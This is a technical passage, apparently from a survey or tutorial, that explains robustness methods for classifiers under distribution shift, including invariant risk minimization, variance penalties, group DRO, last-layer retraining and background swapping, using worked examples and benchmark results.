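*Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, a 2021 paper on why in-distribution tests fail, uses hair colour in a gender classifier to contrast the two kinds of failure. When hair colour was a background feature, with black hair in every training picture and gray hair in every test picture, the predicted probabilities dropped. This resembled the weakened scores in the two-neuron example. When hair colour was linked to gender in training and the link was reversed at test time, the predictions reversed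 too. Gray hair usually comes with an older face, though, so the drop in the first case is clear evidence of hair colour's effect only if the faces were otherwise alike.

### When scenery helps

The apparent harm from a spurious feature depends on the test. In *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023) trained 340 networks on pictures in which each kind of object usually appeared against its own background colour or type of scenery. One test put clear objects on backgrounds that didn't match. The other kept the usual backgrounds but made the objects hard to recognize, for example by blurring them.

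Networks that did better on objects against mismatched backgrounds tended to do worse on blurred objects. The correlation between the two accuracies was −0.94 for coloured backgrounds and −0.88 for natural scenery. A developer who tests only on mismatched backgrounds will therefore favour networks that do badly with blurred objects. Ying and colleagues found that networks did better on both tests if they represented object and background separately and gave the background a small weight.

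This trade-off applies only to spurious features. A model can ignore the lamp without losing accuracy, even when the cat is blurred, because the light is independent of which animal is in the image.

### Irrelevant features in text

OODSelect found the strongest negative correlation in the table above on CivilComments, a text task in which classifiers label online comments as toxic or not. The test data differ in which groups of people the comments mention. Salaudeen and colleagues used language models from BERT to GPT-2, which are small and old by current standards. Mentions of a group could easily be correlated with toxicity in the training comments, which would make them a spurious feature, but the negative correlation in the table doesn't by itself show that these mentions caused the errors.

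The same difficulty arises when a chatbot solves an arithmetic problem correctly but changes its answer after a user adds an irrelevant sentence. If solving the problems in its training text almost always required every number mentioned, an extra number is a spurious feature, because a number's presence in a problem predicted its use in the solution. A switch from a paragraph to a bulleted list is more likely to involve a background feature, since layout probably had little to do with the answer. Twenty pages of unrelated text before the question might be a new value of a background feature, or might make the relevant sentence harder to find. Researchers would need to examine the training text as well as the changed answers to tell these cases apart.

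## Invariant risk minimization under each assumption

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), from Arjovsky and colleagues, searches for a rule that works equally well in every environment, without requiring anyone to specify which features are spurious. It relies on features whose link with the label varies between environments, and background features have no such link.

### The objective and its practical version

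IRM divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a score. Let Rᵉ be the average loss in environment e. The objective is:

minimize over Φ and w: sum over e of Rᵉ(w applied to Φ)

subject to: in every environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w

The first line alone is ERM, and the second restricts the representation. Suppose Φ keeps only the ground, which matches the animal in 80% of one country's pictures and 90% of another's. The best classifier then gives "cow" a probability of 80% for grass in the first country and 90% in the second. No single w is best in both, so the constraint rules out this Φ.

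For the usual losses, the constraint means that the average label given Φ(x) = h is the same in all environments. It applies only to values of h that the environments share.

Solving this problem directly is hard because each constraint is an optimization problem of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation called IRMv1:

minimize over Φ: sum over e of [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (derivative of Rᵉ(w × Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

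- Φ is now the whole model, and its output is the score.
- Rᵉ(Φ) is the ordinary loss in environment e.
- w is a single number that multiplies every score. It always equals 1, and its only purpose is to define the derivative.
- The derivative measures how the loss in environment e would change if all scores grew slightly. For a convex loss, a derivative of zero means that no other multiplier would do better in that environment.
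- λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Fixing w does not restrict the model in principle, because multiplying the representation by ten and dividing the classifier by ten gives the same model. Arjovsky and colleagues considered a more direct penalty, the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment. This penalty works poorly because, as Φ shrinks a spurious input towards zero, the best classifier's weight on that input keeps growing. The distance therefore stays large until the input disappears completely, whereas the squared derivative falls smoothly.

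### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on their Colored MNIST data. They labeled the digits 0–4 as one class and 5–9 as the other, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They colored each digit red or green so that the color disagreed with the final label 20% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

The penalty is easy to calculate for a rule that uses only one feature. Let the score be +s for one colour and −s for the other, and let a be the share of pictures in which the colour agrees with the label. With the logistic loss, the derivative is:

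s × (confidence − a), where confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The penalty is zero only if the rule's confidence equals the rate at which its feature agrees with the label. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, so no single confidence gives a colour rule zero penalty in both. The digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, so a shape rule with 75% confidence has no penalty.

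However, the penalty on the colour rule is small. With a confidence of 85%, which gives the lowest combined loss across the two environments, the colour rule's losses add up to 0.85, compared with 1.12 for the shape rule. The colour rule's squared derivatives add up to only 0.015, so the shape rule has the lower total only when λ is above about 19.

Arjovsky and colleagues report these accuracies:

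| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on digits without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM gave up about 17 points of training accuracy and gained about 50 at test time. It still used colour to some extent, since its accuracy fell by four points when the link reversed. (The ERM network must also have memorized some flipped labels, because no rule can be right for more than 85% of new pictures from the training environments.)

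IRM's benefit depends on how the colour came to be linked with the label. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tests a version in which the colour was linked to the random flips and not directly to the final label. IRM's test error was 45%, much better than ERM's 70% but only slightly better than guessing.

### How many environments IRM needs

Two training environments were enough for Colored MNIST, which has one spurious feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues analyzed what happens with more spurious features, assuming unlimited data from each environment. In their setup, every feature is normally distributed around a mean whose sign depends on the label. The core features have the same means in every environment, while the means of the dₑ "environmental" features differ between environments. The model receives a mixture of all the features.

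If the mixture is linear, the result depends on the number of training environments, E:

- **E > dₑ.** Apart from degenerate cases, every linear representation that satisfies the constraint and has a useful classifier ignores the environmental features.
- **E ≤ dₑ.** If the environments' averages are linearly independent, some representation uses environmental features, satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss than the best rule based on core features. IRM's best solution therefore relies on features that may fail at test time.

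For example, suppose two environmental features, grass and blue sky, each have a noise variance of 1. For cows, grass averages 2 and sky averages 1 in one country, while grass averages 1 and sky averages 2 in the other. The averages for camels are the negatives of these. Each feature's link with the label differs between the countries, but the sum of the features averages 3 for cows and -3 for camels in both, so the constraint allows a rule based on the sum.

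That rule is right 98.3% of the time in both countries. A rule based on a core feature with an average of 1 and the same noise is right only 84.1% of the time. If both links reverse in a test country, the rule based on the sum is wrong 98.3% of the time. A third training country in which grass and sky both average 2 would expose the problem, because the sum would average 4 there.

Real photographs probably have far more environmental features than any dataset has environments. The number of environments required can also grow faster than the number of features. When the relation between the core features and the label is a polynomial of degree p, the guarantee of Ahuja, Wang and colleagues requires the number of environments to grow like nᵖ, where n is the number of inputs. For 100 inputs and a quadratic relation, that is on the order of 10,000 environments.

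For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that satisfies IRM almost perfectly and still fails. Close to the training environments, it uses only core features. Everywhere else, it gives the same answers as the ERM model. The share of training examples that fall outside the first region is at most:

p = exp(−dₑ × min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8)

The parameter ε, which must be above 1, sets the size of the region. With 1,000 environmental features and ε = 1.5, p is about 3 in 100 trillion. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks like p², so no realistic training set would reveal that the model isn't invariant. In a test environment far enough from all the training environments, nearly every example falls outside the region, and the model is no better than ERM. If the environmental features' links with the label also reverse strongly enough, the model's error is above 97.5% minus a small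 correction.

The proof shows that the objective permits such a model, but not that training would find it. Like the swapping rule for the red and yellow pixel, the construction is harmless on the training data and wrong elsewhere.

### When the feature is independent of the label

Now let N be independent of C and Y in every environment, and let P(Y | C) be the same everywhere. N adds nothing to C, so P(Y | C, N) is the same everywhere too. A representation that keeps the whole input, including the light, therefore satisfies the IRM constraint, and the best classifier on top of it is the one that ERM looks for. The constraint does not exclude the ERM solution, so it gives the model no reason to drop N. (It can still exclude a representation that blurs C and N together, such as the sum of muzzle and brightness when one room is brighter than the other. But blurring of that kind usually raises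 the ordinary loss as well.)

In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, if the environmental features all have an average of zero, they become background features. The best linear classifier then gives them no weight, with or without IRM. Feature contamination, however, arises from how gradient steps train a ReLU network, so the useful comparison is between a contaminated network and a clean one.

IRMv1 with the hinge loss can't distinguish them once both fit the training data comfortably. (The following argument is a derivation from the definition of IRMv1, not a published result.) Let m be the product of label and score for one example. With the multiplier w, the loss on that example is:

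max(0, 1 − w × m)

If m exceeds 1 by some margin for every training example, this loss is zero at w = 1 and at nearby values of w, so its derivative at w = 1 is also zero. The loss and the penalty are then both zero in every environment, so the model minimizes the objective for any value of λ.

The two-neuron network that learned from cats and dogs meets this condition. After ten steps, its cat neuron had weights of 0.55 on the core direction and 0.47 on the background direction. If two training environments have background strengths of 1 and 1.1, cats score 1.02 and 1.07 and dogs score −1.02 and −1.07, so the IRMv1 objective is exactly zero. At a background strength of −1, a cat scores only 0.08 and has a hinge loss of 0.92.

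With the logistic loss, the objective is close to zero but never exactly zero. If m is 10 for every example, the loss is 0.000045 and the penalty, before multiplication by λ, is about 0.0000002.

In the two-neuron example, the penalty can't change the direction of training before the network fits the data, as long as the background is the same in every environment. While all pictures have the same m below 1, each environment contributes 1 − m + λm² to the objective, so the penalty multiplies each gradient step by 1 − 2λm. This changes only the length of the step, so the cats still add equal amounts of core and background to the cat neuron. If λ is above 0.5, training stalls at m = 1/(2λ), before the loss reaches zero, and the network is still contaminated.

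A published theorem seems to contradict this. In their 2020 paper, Ahuja and colleagues analyze *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change between environments but P(Y | X) doesn't. One of their examples is scenery that is independent of both the animal's shape and the label. They prove that ERM and IRM then approach the same ideal predictor, which ignores the scenery. The two methods also need similar amounts of data. For the squared loss and a list of H candidate models, these numbers of examples are enough:

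ERM: (8L² / ν²) × log(2H / δ)

IRM: (8L² / ν²) × log(4H / δ)

L is an upper limit on the loss, ν is the acceptable excess loss and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. (IRM also has a second requirement, independent of H, that matters only if it is the larger of the two.) With a million candidates and δ = 5%, IRM needs about 4% more examples than ERM.

Both methods succeed in the theorem's setting but can fail in the derivation's. The theorem assumes that every environment, including the test environment, covers the same range of inputs. If the training photographs include every kind of light, a model that misuses the light has a higher training loss, and ERM corrects it. The cat-and-dog app fails because sunlight is outside the range of light in its training photographs.

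Arjovsky and colleagues anticipate much of this in the dialogue between two students that closes their paper. One student notes that when people label pictures consistently, P(Y | X) tends to be stable and ERM has a good chance of succeeding. The other points out that ERM can still fail if the environments cover different ranges of inputs. Nothing then guarantees good predictions outside the training range unless the developer assumes that the right rule is simple.

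### Penalizing the variance of the score

In 2021, Ahuja and colleagues looked for an objective that would work when the core features determine the label and the other features take values outside their training range. They first proved that ERM and IRM can both fail in this situation, even for linear classifiers. In their coin-flip example, many linear rules that use the spurious feature classify the training data perfectly. They all satisfy IRM's constraint for the error rate, and adding more environments of the same kind doesn't exclude any of them.

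Their remedy is a preference for scores that contain little information, measured by entropy. Entropy is hard to minimize directly, so they penalize the variance of the scores, which sets an upper limit on it:

sum over e of [ loss + λ × squared derivative from IRMv1 + γ × variance of the scores ]

With λ = 0, the method is called IB-ERM, after the information bottleneck. With both penalties, it is IB-IRM.

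The variance penalty does act on background features. Suppose a linear score is a × muzzle + c × brightness. Because muzzle and brightness are independent, the variance is:

a² × (variance of muzzle) + c² × (variance of brightness)

The light can only add to the variance, so the penalty favours c = 0. Ahuja and colleagues' theorem covers non-core features of the form A × core features + noise, where A describes their link with the core. They prove that every solution of IB-ERM and IB-IRM then works in all test environments where the core features stay in their training range, while ERM and IRM also have solutions that fail. Setting A to zero turns the non-core features into background features, and the theorem's conditions allow this. (The paper is about spurious features, so its application here is an inference.)

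The theorem requires the noise to vary in training. A pixel that is always red has zero variance, so putting weight on it adds nothing to the penalty. The theorem also covers only linear models, although the same preference appears in the two-neuron network. Suppose the background strength is 0.8 in half the training pictures and 1 in the rest. A contaminated network with equal weights on core and background, scaled so that its weakest training scores are ±1, scores the other pictures ±1.11. Its scores have a variance of 1.12, compared with 1 for a clean network whose scores are all ±1. If the background never varies, both networks have a variance of 1 and the penalty doesn't favor either one.

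Ahuja and colleagues compared the four methods on Colored MNIST, with and without label noise, and on two sets of photographs.

| Test accuracy | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, noisy labels | 16.8% | 67.0% | 50.2% | 67.7% |
| Colored MNIST, no label noise | 60.3% | 61.5% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 49.8% | 54.6% | 56.4% | 54.1% |
| COCO (photographs) | 22.7% | 18.5% | 31.7% | 25.1% |

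On the two digit tasks, the results follow the theory closely. The IRM penalty matters most when colour contains information about the noise in the label, and the variance penalty matters most when it doesn't. The results on photographs are less clear, with standard deviations of 4.4 points for ERM on Terra Incognita and 10.2 points for IRM on COCO.

Combining the penalties can also fail. On a simulated task where the core features determine the label, IB-IRM had an error of 0% with three training environments and 43% with six, while IB-ERM's error stayed at or below 2%. None of these tasks isolates a background feature like the lamp, so they don't test the penalty on one.

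### Making environments look alike

Other methods try to give the representation the same distribution in every environment. *Domain-adversarial training* (DANN) adds a second network that predicts the environment from the representation, and trains the representation to make these predictions fail. *CORAL* penalizes differences between environments in the features' covariance, which is how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

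These methods can detect a background feature that IRM overlooks, provided its distribution differs between the training environments. Take the rule 1.2 × muzzle + 2 × (brightness − 1), which labels every animal a cat in sunlight at brightness 2. The table shows how it looks to each penalty when the training photographs come from two rooms. (The numbers use the hinge loss, with loss and penalty added over the rooms.)

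| Brightness in the two rooms | Loss | IRMv1 penalty, before λ | Difference between rooms in average score | Variance added by light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 in both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 or 1.05, equally often in both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Always 0.95 in one, always 1.05 in the other | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Always 1 in one, always 1.4 in the other | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

The variance penalty can detect the problem only if the light varies somewhere in the training data, and DANN can detect it only if the light varies between rooms. A version of CORAL that compares only covariances would miss the problem in all four cases, because a brighter lamp shifts all of a room's scores by the same amount without changing their spread. It would detect the problem only if one room's light varied more than the other's. The IRMv1 penalty is positive only in the last case, where the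 ordinary loss is already much larger.

The situation is reversed for the cows and camels. If each country has equally many cows and camels, and the ground matches the animal in 80% of one country's pictures and 90% of the other's, then half of each country's pictures show grass. A representation that keeps only the ground therefore has the same distribution in both countries. DANN and CORAL would accept this representation, but IRM would reject it because a picture with grass is more likely to show a cow in the second country.

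Alignment can also destroy core features. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which the quantity that causes the label varies more in one environment than in another, so matching the distributions would distort it. Differences in label frequency cause the same problem. Suppose 30% of one hospital's slides contain tumours and 70% of another's do. A classifier on a perfectly aligned representation must predict tumours equally often in both hospitals, so its two error rates must add up to at least 40%. Matching the distributions separately for each label avoids this, and Arjovsky and colleagues note that it could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does. It still fails if, for example, some digits are more common in one environment than in another.

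A true background feature doesn't pose this difficulty, because the core features and labels have the same distribution everywhere. Even then, a non-linear network could learn to ignore brightness between 0.95 and 1.05 but still respond to a brightness of 2.

### Comparisons with ERM

Zhang and colleagues tested many of these methods on DomainNet, using 40 classes of pictures in four styles. They trained on clipart, paintings and photographs, and tested on sketches. They compared 15 training methods, including ERM, IRM, DANN, CORAL, IB-ERM, IB-IRM and group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high losses. All the networks had the same architecture and started from random weights. The researchers searched randomly over each method's settings and chose models by their accuracy on the training styles.

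They plot all 15 methods together as "standard models", so the comparison doesn't rank IRM against ERM. None of the 15 had as much effective robustness as the student network that copied CLIP, although that student still did much worse than CLIP on sketches.

Zhang and colleagues also cite two broader benchmarks, WILDS and DomainBed, on which no method significantly outperformed ERM in fair comparisons. Two of IRM's inventors, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, created DomainBed.

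We would expect results like these if spurious features caused most of the failures, but we would also expect at least the IRM results if background features did. DomainNet offered three training environments, which by Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem is enough for at most two environmental features, even in a linear model. DANN and CORAL are a better test of the background explanation, since the three training styles differ greatly and give an alignment penalty large differences to reduce. But sketches are a new style, and a network can represent the three training styles alike without doing the same for a fourth.

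Robust networks don't seem to need aligned representations. On PACS, CLIP did much better on sketches than the ERM network, yet the styles were easier to tell apart in CLIP's representation. DANN would penalize that representation heavily because the environment is so easy to predict from it.

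## Group reweighting, last-layer retraining and background randomization under each assumption

Invariant risk minimization requires knowing which environment each training picture came from. Group-robustness methods usually require more specific information, the value of the non-core feature in each picture (such as grass or sand), so that they can give rare groups more weight.

### Training for the worst group

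*Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO), as Sagawa and colleagues define it, replaces the average loss with the loss on the worst group:

minimize over models: max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

This protects against any mixture of the training groups, because a test set's average loss is the average of the group losses, weighted by each group's share of the examples, and can't exceed the largest of them.

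The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After each example, it raises the weight of that example's group, by more if the loss was high, and rescales all the weights so they add up to 1. It then takes a gradient step scaled by the group's weight. This adds less than 5% to the running time.

In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on matching scenery:

| | On water | On land |
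|---|---|---|
| Water birds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Land birds | 184 | 3,498 |

In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often against the two kinds of scenery. Sagawa and colleagues also used CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the label is hair colour and the rarest group is blond men. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
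|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With the usual settings, ERM and group DRO both produce networks that fit practically every training picture. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so either network is nearly optimal for both objectives. A strong penalty (10,000 times the usual one for Waterbirds) prevents a perfect fit, and the two objectives then favor different networks. With this penalty, the ERM network got only 35.7% of the training pictures in its worst group right, while the group DRO network got 97.5%.

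The penalized group DRO network still generalized worse on small groups. Its accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test on the smallest group and by 1.0 point on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This term is about eight times larger for the 56 water birds on land than for the 3,498 land birds on land. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

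A simpler method, *reweighting*, gives each group a fixed weight inversely proportional to its size, regardless of how hard the group is to fit. In a separate comparison on Waterbirds, it reached 88.0%, against 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ERM. But on MultiNLI, a text task about whether one sentence contradicts another, reweighting reached only 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4% and well below group DRO's 77.7%.

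### Four training sets

Reweighting depends only on the group counts. Each training set below has 200 pictures, and the weights in each non-empty group add up to 50.

| Case | Group counts | Weight per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Grass and sand | Cow on grass 95, cow on sand 5, camel on grass 5, camel on sand 95 | 0.53 on usual ground, 10 on unusual ground |
| Two lamps | Cat dim 50, cat bright 50, dog dim 50, dog bright 50 | 1 |
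| Dark room | Cat lit 95, cat dark 5, dog lit 95, dog dark 5 | 0.53 if lit, 10 if dark |
| Sunlight | Cat under lamp 100, cat in sunlight 0, dog under lamp 100, dog in sunlight 0 | 0.5 under the lamp |

In the grass and sand example, reweighting removes the link between ground and label. It lowers the probability of a cow given grass from 95% to 50%, so a rule based on the ground does no better than guessing on the weighted data.

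With the two lamps, every weight is 1, so the weighted loss and its gradient steps are the same as in ERM. Reweighting therefore can't prevent feature contamination here.

Group DRO can still have an effect here, because groups of equal size can have different losses. In the two-neuron network, u is the core direction, v is the background direction and b is the strength of the background. When b was 0 in half the pictures and 0.9 in the rest, ordinary training left the cat neuron at about 1u + 0.32v. If training instead always concentrates on the groups with the highest loss, then after the first step it concentrates on the pictures with b = 0. These add only u, so the neuron ends near 1u + 0.02v. (This calculation and the next are derived from the training rule and are not published results.) The developer would have to record b for each picture, and if b never varied, group DRO would have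 no such groups to compare.

In the dark room, darkness is already independent of the label, but reweighting can still help. Let b be 1 in lit pictures and 0 in dark ones, with the same starting weights and step size as before. In ordinary training, the lit pictures reach zero loss after 11 steps, with the cat neuron at about 0.60u + 0.50v. The dark pictures make up only 5% of the data, so raising the core weight to 1 takes another 162 steps. With reweighting, all the pictures reach zero loss within 26 steps, and the neuron ends at 1u + 0.35v. After 26 steps of ordinary training, a cat in a dark picture scores only 0.63.

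Group weights also cancel chance associations. If seven of ten dark pictures happened to show cats, the weights would still give dark cats and dark dogs the same total weight. But a large network can memorize ten pictures, and once the loss on them is zero, their weights no longer affect training.

In the sunlight case, the sunlit groups contain no training pictures, so there is nothing in them to reweight and group DRO has no average loss to minimize for them. Reweighting the lamp-lit pictures only changes the mixture of lamp-lit pictures and can't add sunlight.

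The same photographs can produce either the grass-and-sand counts or the dark-room counts, depending on whether the developer records if the ground is grass or if it is typical of the animal. In the second case, each species has 95 typical pictures and 5 untypical ones. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses a theoretical model of this kind. It illustrates the model with cows and camels, but the feature that defines the model's groups is independent of the core features and the label. The weights are the same under either description. However, a developer who checked only whether "typical" correlated with the species would find no correlation and might overlook the link with grass.

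Liu and colleagues' results show that the share of a rare group can matter even without a correlation. They analyze a strong pre-trained student model that learns from labels produced by a weaker teacher model. In their linear setting, if the rare group's share is the same in both models' training data, the student outperforms the teacher given enough of these labels. If the shares differ, the student may not outperform the teacher even with unlimited labels.

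### The four cases in a large benchmark

In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets and sorted the datasets by their dominant type of shift. Three of the four types match cases above: *spurious correlation* (grass and sand), *attribute imbalance* (the dark room) and *attribute generalization* (sunlight). The fourth, *class imbalance*, concerns rare labels. The case of the two lamps involves none of these shifts.

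They also split networks into a feature extractor and a last layer, and balanced the training data for only one part. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM.

| Type of shift | Balancing the feature extractor | Balancing the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

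The comparison of the 20 methods showed similar results. The methods consistently improved performance under spurious correlation and class imbalance, helped little under attribute imbalance, and did slightly worse than ERM under attribute generalization.

This agrees with the counts, but the support is weaker than it looks. The methods had no attribute labels in the main comparison, so those designed to balance groups balanced the classes instead. That does nothing in the dark room, where the classes are already balanced, so the comparison doesn't show how much proper group weights would help. The attribute-generalization datasets also don't isolate background features. One contains the ImageNet pictures from *Noise or Signal* with altered scenery, where the original scenery was linked to the class. Another, Living17, tests broad animal classes on kinds of animal missing from training, which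 changes the core features.

Some methods try to find the rare groups without attribute labels. *Just Train Twice*, for example, trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. In Yang and colleagues' comparison it did slightly better than ERM on Waterbirds (71.2% against 69.1%) but worse on CelebA (48.3% against 57.6%). Qiu and colleagues explain one way such methods can fail. These methods depend on a network learning the spurious feature first, so that its early errors reveal the rare groups, but with staircase features it learns core and spurious features together. For a background feature like the lamp, there may be no errors to find, because the first network can classify every indoor picture correctly.

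Developers also need a way to choose between trained models. Yang and colleagues found that, on average over six datasets, choosing by accuracy on the worst class gave worst-group accuracy only 1.8 points below the best possible choice, compared with 15.0 points below when choosing by overall accuracy. Neither criterion would help with the cat-and-dog app, since a contaminated network and a clean one can both classify cats and dogs indoors perfectly.

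### Replacing the last layer

Retraining the last layer on balanced data worked well for spurious correlations because the rest of the network had already learned the core features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by training networks on Waterbirds pictures and replacing the scenery in the test pictures with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, and from 38.4% to 94.6% for a network whose training birds all stood on matching scenery.

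Last-layer retraining trains the whole network by ERM, discards the last layer, and trains a new one on a small dataset with the same number of examples from each group. A penalty sets many of the new layer's weights to zero. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Network | Data for the new last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ERM | None, original layer kept | 74.9% | 46.9% |
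| Ordinary ERM | Balanced training pictures | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Ordinary ERM | Balanced held-out pictures | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ERM without the rare groups | None, original layer kept | 31.9% | 21.7% |
| ERM without the rare groups | Balanced training pictures | 89.9% | 89.0% |

On CelebA, last-layer retraining works better when the feature extractor was not trained on the rare pictures used for retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that a network represents rare pictures it was trained on differently from new pictures of the same kind, so a last layer retrained on those training pictures faces a shift at test time.

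The last two rows show that last-layer retraining needs the rare groups to fit the new last layer, but not to train the feature extractor. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) removed the rare Waterbirds groups from both stages and got a worst-group accuracy of 15.1%, below the 33.4% of ordinary ERM.

Last-layer retraining works best when core and spurious features have separate neurons, as in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. Feature contamination, which mixes both in the same neuron, would make retraining harder because reducing that neuron's output weight weakens both kinds of feature.

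Kirichenko and colleagues' results suggest that such mixing was weak on Waterbirds, where a network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the scenery alone. In the two-neuron network at b = 1, by contrast, the core part u alone scores 0.5, the background v alone scores 0, and the two together score 1. However, scenery is a spurious feature in Waterbirds, and the networks were pre-trained on ImageNet, so a background feature might mix more strongly in a network trained from scratch.

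### A new last layer for the two-neuron network

The two-neuron example shows exactly when this repair can work. The derivation below is not a published result. The trained neurons are (u + v)/2 for cats and (−u + v)/2 for dogs. The table gives the cat neuron's output first, then the dog neuron's.

| b | Cat picture | Dog picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.25, 0 | 0, 0.25 |
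| −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

At b = −0.5, the hidden activations still separate the classes. The original last layer gives scores of only ±0.25, but a last layer with output weights of 4 and −4 gives scores of ±1 and a hinge loss of zero. If the original layer also had a constant term of −0.3, it would label every animal a dog, and retraining would correct that too.

At b = −1, the first layer produces the same output for cats and dogs, so no choice of last-layer weights can separate them, even with more labeled pictures at b = −1.

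Retraining can also correct errors in strong light. The earlier network with unequal neurons mislabeled a dog at b = 4, where the neurons' outputs were 1.5 and 1.3. Output weights of 1 and −2 lower the dog's score from +0.2 to −1.1. A cat at b = 4 still scores 2.5, and the network still classifies the training pictures correctly.

In all these cases the developer needs labeled pictures with the new background. Pictures with b = 1 provide no reason to change the last layer, because the original layer already fits them perfectly. Balanced groups of indoor photographs therefore won't fix the app, but a modest number of labeled photographs from the garden might.

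### Looking at earlier layers

Information missing from the last hidden layer may still be present earlier in the network. In the two-neuron network, the input is yu + bv, where y is the label, so a linear classifier along u gives the correct label at any b. Training a linear classifier on indoor pictures alone would produce this classifier, as in the linear version of the network.

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, tried the equivalent in deep networks. They froze trained networks, trained a linear classifier on each layer and compared the best earlier layer with the last hidden layer. These are worst-group accuracies for classifiers trained only on ID pictures:

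| Data | Last hidden layer | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA (several spurious attributes) | 20.8% | 46.0% |

Spurious correlations dominate those datasets. CIFAR-10C is closer to the lamp example, because its makers applied noise and other alterations to CIFAR-10 test pictures of every class. Using an earlier layer raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10C by 2 to 5 points when the classifiers trained without altered pictures. When they trained with altered pictures, the gain was 6.3 points for a ResNet and 1.3 for a vision Transformer. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and paintings, the gain was only about a third of a point.

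The last hidden layer loses some useful information, though often not much. Uselis and Oh used held-out OOD pictures to choose the best layer, which a developer with only indoor photographs couldn't do. The layer just before the last hidden layer would be a reasonable default, since it did better than the last hidden layer on all three datasets in the table.

They attribute the advantage to earlier layers being less sensitive to distribution shift. To measure sensitivity, they compared the distance between training and test pictures of one group with the distances among that group's training pictures. For rare groups, the difference was largest in the last hidden layer. But both sets of pictures come from the same group, such as blond men, so the measure may reflect memorization of the training pictures more than a response to new conditions. It therefore doesn't show whether feature contamination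 caused the loss.

### Changing the feature in the training pictures

Developers can also change the non-core feature itself. Suppose they replace N in every training picture with a random value from a distribution R of their own choosing, without regard to the label. The training distribution becomes:

P′(N, C, Y) = R(N) × P(C, Y)

Randomization breaks any link between N and Y, so grass and sand become unrelated to Y, as the two lamps already were. It can also help with a feature that had no such link, such as the lamp, but only because R can include values that the original pictures lacked.

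In the two-neuron network, suppose the developer randomly sets b to 1 or −1 in each picture. The cats at b = 1 and those at b = −1 push the background weight in opposite directions. With the same training rule as before, the cat neuron ends at 1.025u − 0.005v after 21 steps, and a cat at b = −1 scores 1.03 instead of zero.

Roder and Schweighofer automated this for scenery. Their method, AutoBackSwap, has three steps:

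1. A small network marks which patches of each picture belong to the object.
2. An image generator fills the hole that the object leaves in the scenery.
3. During training, the program pastes objects onto randomly chosen scenery, after shifting, rotating and resizing them.

They compared it with other methods on Waterbirds, with and without the rare groups, and on Spurious Vehicles, their own synthetic image dataset in which the pairings of vehicle and setting change at test time. The numbers are worst-group accuracies.

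| Method | Waterbirds, all groups | Waterbirds, no rare groups | Spurious Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% | 9.5% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% | 4.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% | 9.2% |
| AutoBackSwap | Over 92.7% | 92.2% | 87.2% |

(Group DRO scores lower here than in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, probably because Roder and Schweighofer didn't use group information to decide when to stop training.)

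Without the rare groups, every water bird is on water and every land bird is on land. Reweighting has no examples of the missing combinations to upweight, but swapping backgrounds can create them because both kinds of scenery occur in the training set. The gains were smaller on Spawrious, a set of generated dog pictures. Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.3% to 64.3% on the hardest version, in which each breed appears in two settings. On the easiest version, AutoBackSwap did no better than ERM.

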